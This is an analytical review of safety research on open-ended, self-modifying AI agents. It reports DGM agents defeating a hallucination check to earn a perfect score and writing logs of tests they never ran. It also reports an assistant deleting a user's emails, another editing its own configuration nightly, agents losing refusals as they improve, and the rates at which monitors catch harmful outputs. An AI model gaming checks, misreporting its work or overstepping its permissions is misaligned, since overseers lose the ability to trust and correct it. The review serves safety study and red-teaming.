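*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the underlying problem as a tension between creativity and control. What designers want, what a search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. A search for a high score at least rewards something close to the designer's goal, while a search for novelty gives the designer less direct influence over the outcome. The paper compares the designer to someone regulating an economy.

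They report no experiments and offer few firm recommendations, but they suggest a useful test of how predictable a search is. Researchers would run it for a while, copy its state and continue the copies with different random seeds. If the copies produced very different agents, a safety review of one run would be a poor guide to the next.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Part of their definition of an open-ended system is that it keeps producing things that are harder to predict than what came before. So whatever overseers know today, the system will later produce something they are less able to anticipate. Approving today's agents therefore gives limited assurance about their distant descendants. Sheth and colleagues also argue that speed, novelty and safety trade off against one another, so a system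 can't maximise all three.

The argument about prediction is sound for systems that fit the definition, but existing self-modifying agents may not fit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), for example, optimized for a fixed benchmark and mostly made conventional changes. An unfamiliar agent is also not necessarily dangerous. The real incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite mostly involve adaptive assistants, and there is no sign that a search for novelty caused them. One assistant started deleting a user's emails after an instruction to ask first dropped out of its working memory. Such cases show the danger of agents whose instructions can change or disappear, rather than the danger of diversity.

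Diversity may make cheating more likely to appear but easier to recover from. Ways to cheat a test are often unusual, so a search that rewards unusual behaviour will try more of them and could plausibly uncover flaws in the scoring. Once a greedy search finds a way to cheat, it will build on nothing else, whereas a search with an archive can still return to agents that don't cheat.

### Cheating and rollback in the Darwin Gödel Machine

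In one of two relevant cases in the DGM's records, agents whose context had become very long sometimes wrote logs of passing tests they had never run. The false log stayed in the context for later steps, and the agent carried on as if its changes had passed. Sakana AI, in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes this as reward hacking, while Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination. Hallucination seems the better description, because an invented log would not help an agent pass the benchmark's real tests.

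The other case is clearly reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations with a score that rewarded agents for not making up tool use. The top agent scored a perfect 2.0 by defeating the check instead of solving the problem. The runner-up scored 1.67 by partly solving it, without cheating. The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves, and they cheated more often when it was visible.

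Diversity probably didn't cause this cheating. The DGM has no reward for unusual behaviour, and any search using the same score would have favoured the cheating agent. But the archive kept the honest runner-up, which a search that kept only the top scorer would have lost. It also kept the cheating agent, whose high score made it more likely to be chosen as a parent. An archive therefore helps only if someone notices the cheating and removes the agent or corrects its score.

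Supporters of archives reply that archives make this kind of correction possible because they record each agent's parent and what each edit changed. Sakana AI credits this lineage with exposing the cheating quickly. However, the lineage exposed the cheating only after an agent had earned a perfect score, and Sakana AI acknowledges that prevention needs more work. The conditions for detection were also favourable. The experiment used three tasks and a narrow goal, the cheating took only two edits, and the researchers had explicitly told the agents not to tamper with that part of the system.

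A record is useful only if someone reads it in time. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an assistant that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Even a careful reader may struggle to tell which of many edits caused a problem. But overseers can undo a single scaffold edit and repeat the test, which is much harder with one round of weight training.

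A greedy search that saves every version records lineage as completely as a diverse archive does, and its record is simpler to follow. A diverse archive adds a choice of places to restart after a fault is found, but the value of that choice depends on when the fault arose. If 60 of 80 agents descend from the one that introduced it, discarding them all would remove three quarters of the archive.

Rollback is even harder when branches share experience, as in Weng and colleagues' group system, because a fault can spread well beyond the direct descendants of the agent where it started. Rollback also can't undo an email that an agent has already sent.

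### Do agents become less safe as they improve?

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents lose safe behaviour while improving on ordinary tasks. It looked at changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent collected lessons from three rounds of software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the experiment, but only 54.4% with the lessons in its context. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate to only 66.9%.

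Unsafe habits sometimes appeared suddenly. One simulated customer-service agent behaved consistently for 50 rounds, then got a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions had jumped. When training updated the model's weights, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Reviewing an agent after every few dozen changes could therefore catch gradual damage but miss a sudden change until it had affected users.

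Tools caused problems from the start. In 25 test cases, agents built a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of attempts were unsafe. Agents were even worse at judging outside code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, even the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time to turn those projects into tools.

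The workflow result is the most relevant to diversity. After 20 rounds of optimisation for coding, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers separately and then chose or combined the best. That final step tended to favour more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful. If each attempt were refused independently 36.3% of the time and any answer was chosen over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 4.8% of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, although the attempts were probably not independent.

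When selection rewards only helpfulness, more attempts can make an agent more capable and less safe. A varied archive could have the same problem if users try several of its agents and keep whichever completes a forbidden request.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying assistants with matched versions that could not change. The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks set in a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and other records. In each sequence, five ordinary tasks give the assistant opportunities to change its instructions, memory or tools. Das and colleagues then switch off self-modification and run five safety tests, each of which the assistant can complete safely.

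Across three models, the self-modifying assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanged assistants failed none. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the self-modifying one would fail. A fairer comparison counts every version of the tests they tried. On that count, self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Even this eight-point gap may be too large, since the researchers were looking for such a difference. The self-modifying assistants also completed more tasks in the final tests, 47.2% against 35.7% for the unchanged ones.

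Failure rates were 56% when the assistant could change its tools, 39% when it could change its instructions and 37% when it could change its memory. One assistant, for example, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when a later user asked it to. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those that came from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. Oversight of agents that rewrite their scaffolds therefore has to include checking the code itself.

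Neither study reports a measure of diversity among its main results, so neither shows that narrowing made agents less safe or that an archive would have protected them. A simpler explanation for the loss of safety is that the agents learned from feedback on task success, which gives little credit for caution. Testing the role of diversity would require running greedy and varied searches with the same feedback, then comparing the safety of equally capable agents from each.

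### Using quality-diversity methods to find failures

Diversity is more directly useful in red-teaming, where people or programs look for inputs that make a model behave badly. A search for the single most effective prompt may return many variants of one prompt, leaving most other weaknesses untested.

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) uses MAP-Elites to search for a varied set of prompts that make a model fail. One side of its grid lists types of risk and the other lists styles of prompt. Each cell keeps the most effective prompt found for its combination of the two. A language model writes new prompts by changing old ones, and another model judges the responses. Later systems keep this basic structure but change what they store, with Ruby Teaming adding a memory of earlier changes and RainbowPlus keeping several prompts per cell.

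The grid shows overseers which combinations of risk and style they have tested. With ten types of risk and ten styles, for example, 40 successful prompts in different cells would reveal a broader problem than 40 in one cell. But an empty cell could mean either that the model is safe there or that the search was too weak to find a failure. The grid also can't reveal a type of risk that nobody listed. And if the judge shares the tested model's blind spots, it will mark some harmful responses as safe.

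A completed grid also goes out of date when an agent modifies itself. Its prompts can still show whether old failures have returned, but a new tool may create failures that no earlier version could have had. Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend red-teaming the whole process as it develops, not just a single version of the model.

### Safety as a score, a descriptor or an entry condition

Overseers can also build safety into the search. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolves scaffolds for safety as well as capability. Treating safety as something to improve makes sense when more of it is always better, but capability may compensate for poor safety.

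Suppose agent X solves 60% of its tasks and passes 70% of safety tests, while agent Y solves 50% and passes 95%. If both measures count equally, Y wins by 72.5 to 65. If capability counts for 80% of the score, X wins by 62 to 59. A search can avoid weights by keeping every agent that no other agent beats on both measures. It would keep both X and Y, but it would also keep an agent that failed almost every safety test if that agent solved the most tasks.

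Using safety as a descriptor has an even stronger effect of this kind. MAP-Elites would keep the most capable agent at each level of safety, including the lowest, and would breed from all of them equally often. This is a poor way to produce agents for real use, but it is useful for red-teaming in a sandbox because it shows how capable unsafe agents can become and which changes make them unsafe.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a variation that could make descriptors more useful. They would give the search lists of desirable and forbidden niches, and test whether it can fill the desirable ones without ever discovering a high-scoring solution in a forbidden one. This is harder than deleting unsafe agents afterwards, because the search has to predict which niche an edit will lead to before testing the result.

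An entry condition instead rejects every agent that fails a minimum standard, whatever its other scores. The DGM already requires new agents to show that they can still edit code, and it could require them to pass safety tests in the same way. Sheth and colleagues suggest related limits, such as keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe and restricting how much an agent can change in one step. Such limits prevent capability from making up for a serious safety failure, but they also remove agents whose descendants might have been both safe and more capable.

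There also have to be enough tests. If an agent must pass all 20 safety tests to enter the archive, one that behaves unsafely 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting in. If a search produced 80 such agents, about 29 would enter. With 100 tests, each agent's chance would fall to 0.6%. Running that many tests on every child could take a lot of compute, so a search might use a few tests for entry and more before an agent can become a parent.

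For agents that people intend to use, an entry condition seems the safest first step for excluding behaviour that is never acceptable. A score can then reward improvement beyond that minimum, while descriptors preserve different ways of solving tasks. The tests and their records should stay outside the agents' control, because the DGM agent that cheated to earn a high score could have passed a poorly protected entry test just as easily.

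The minimum safety score should also stay fixed across generations. If each child only had to be nearly as safe as its parent, a loss of one percentage point per generation would look acceptable every time. An agent line that passed 95% of its safety tests at the start would pass only 75% after 20 generations.
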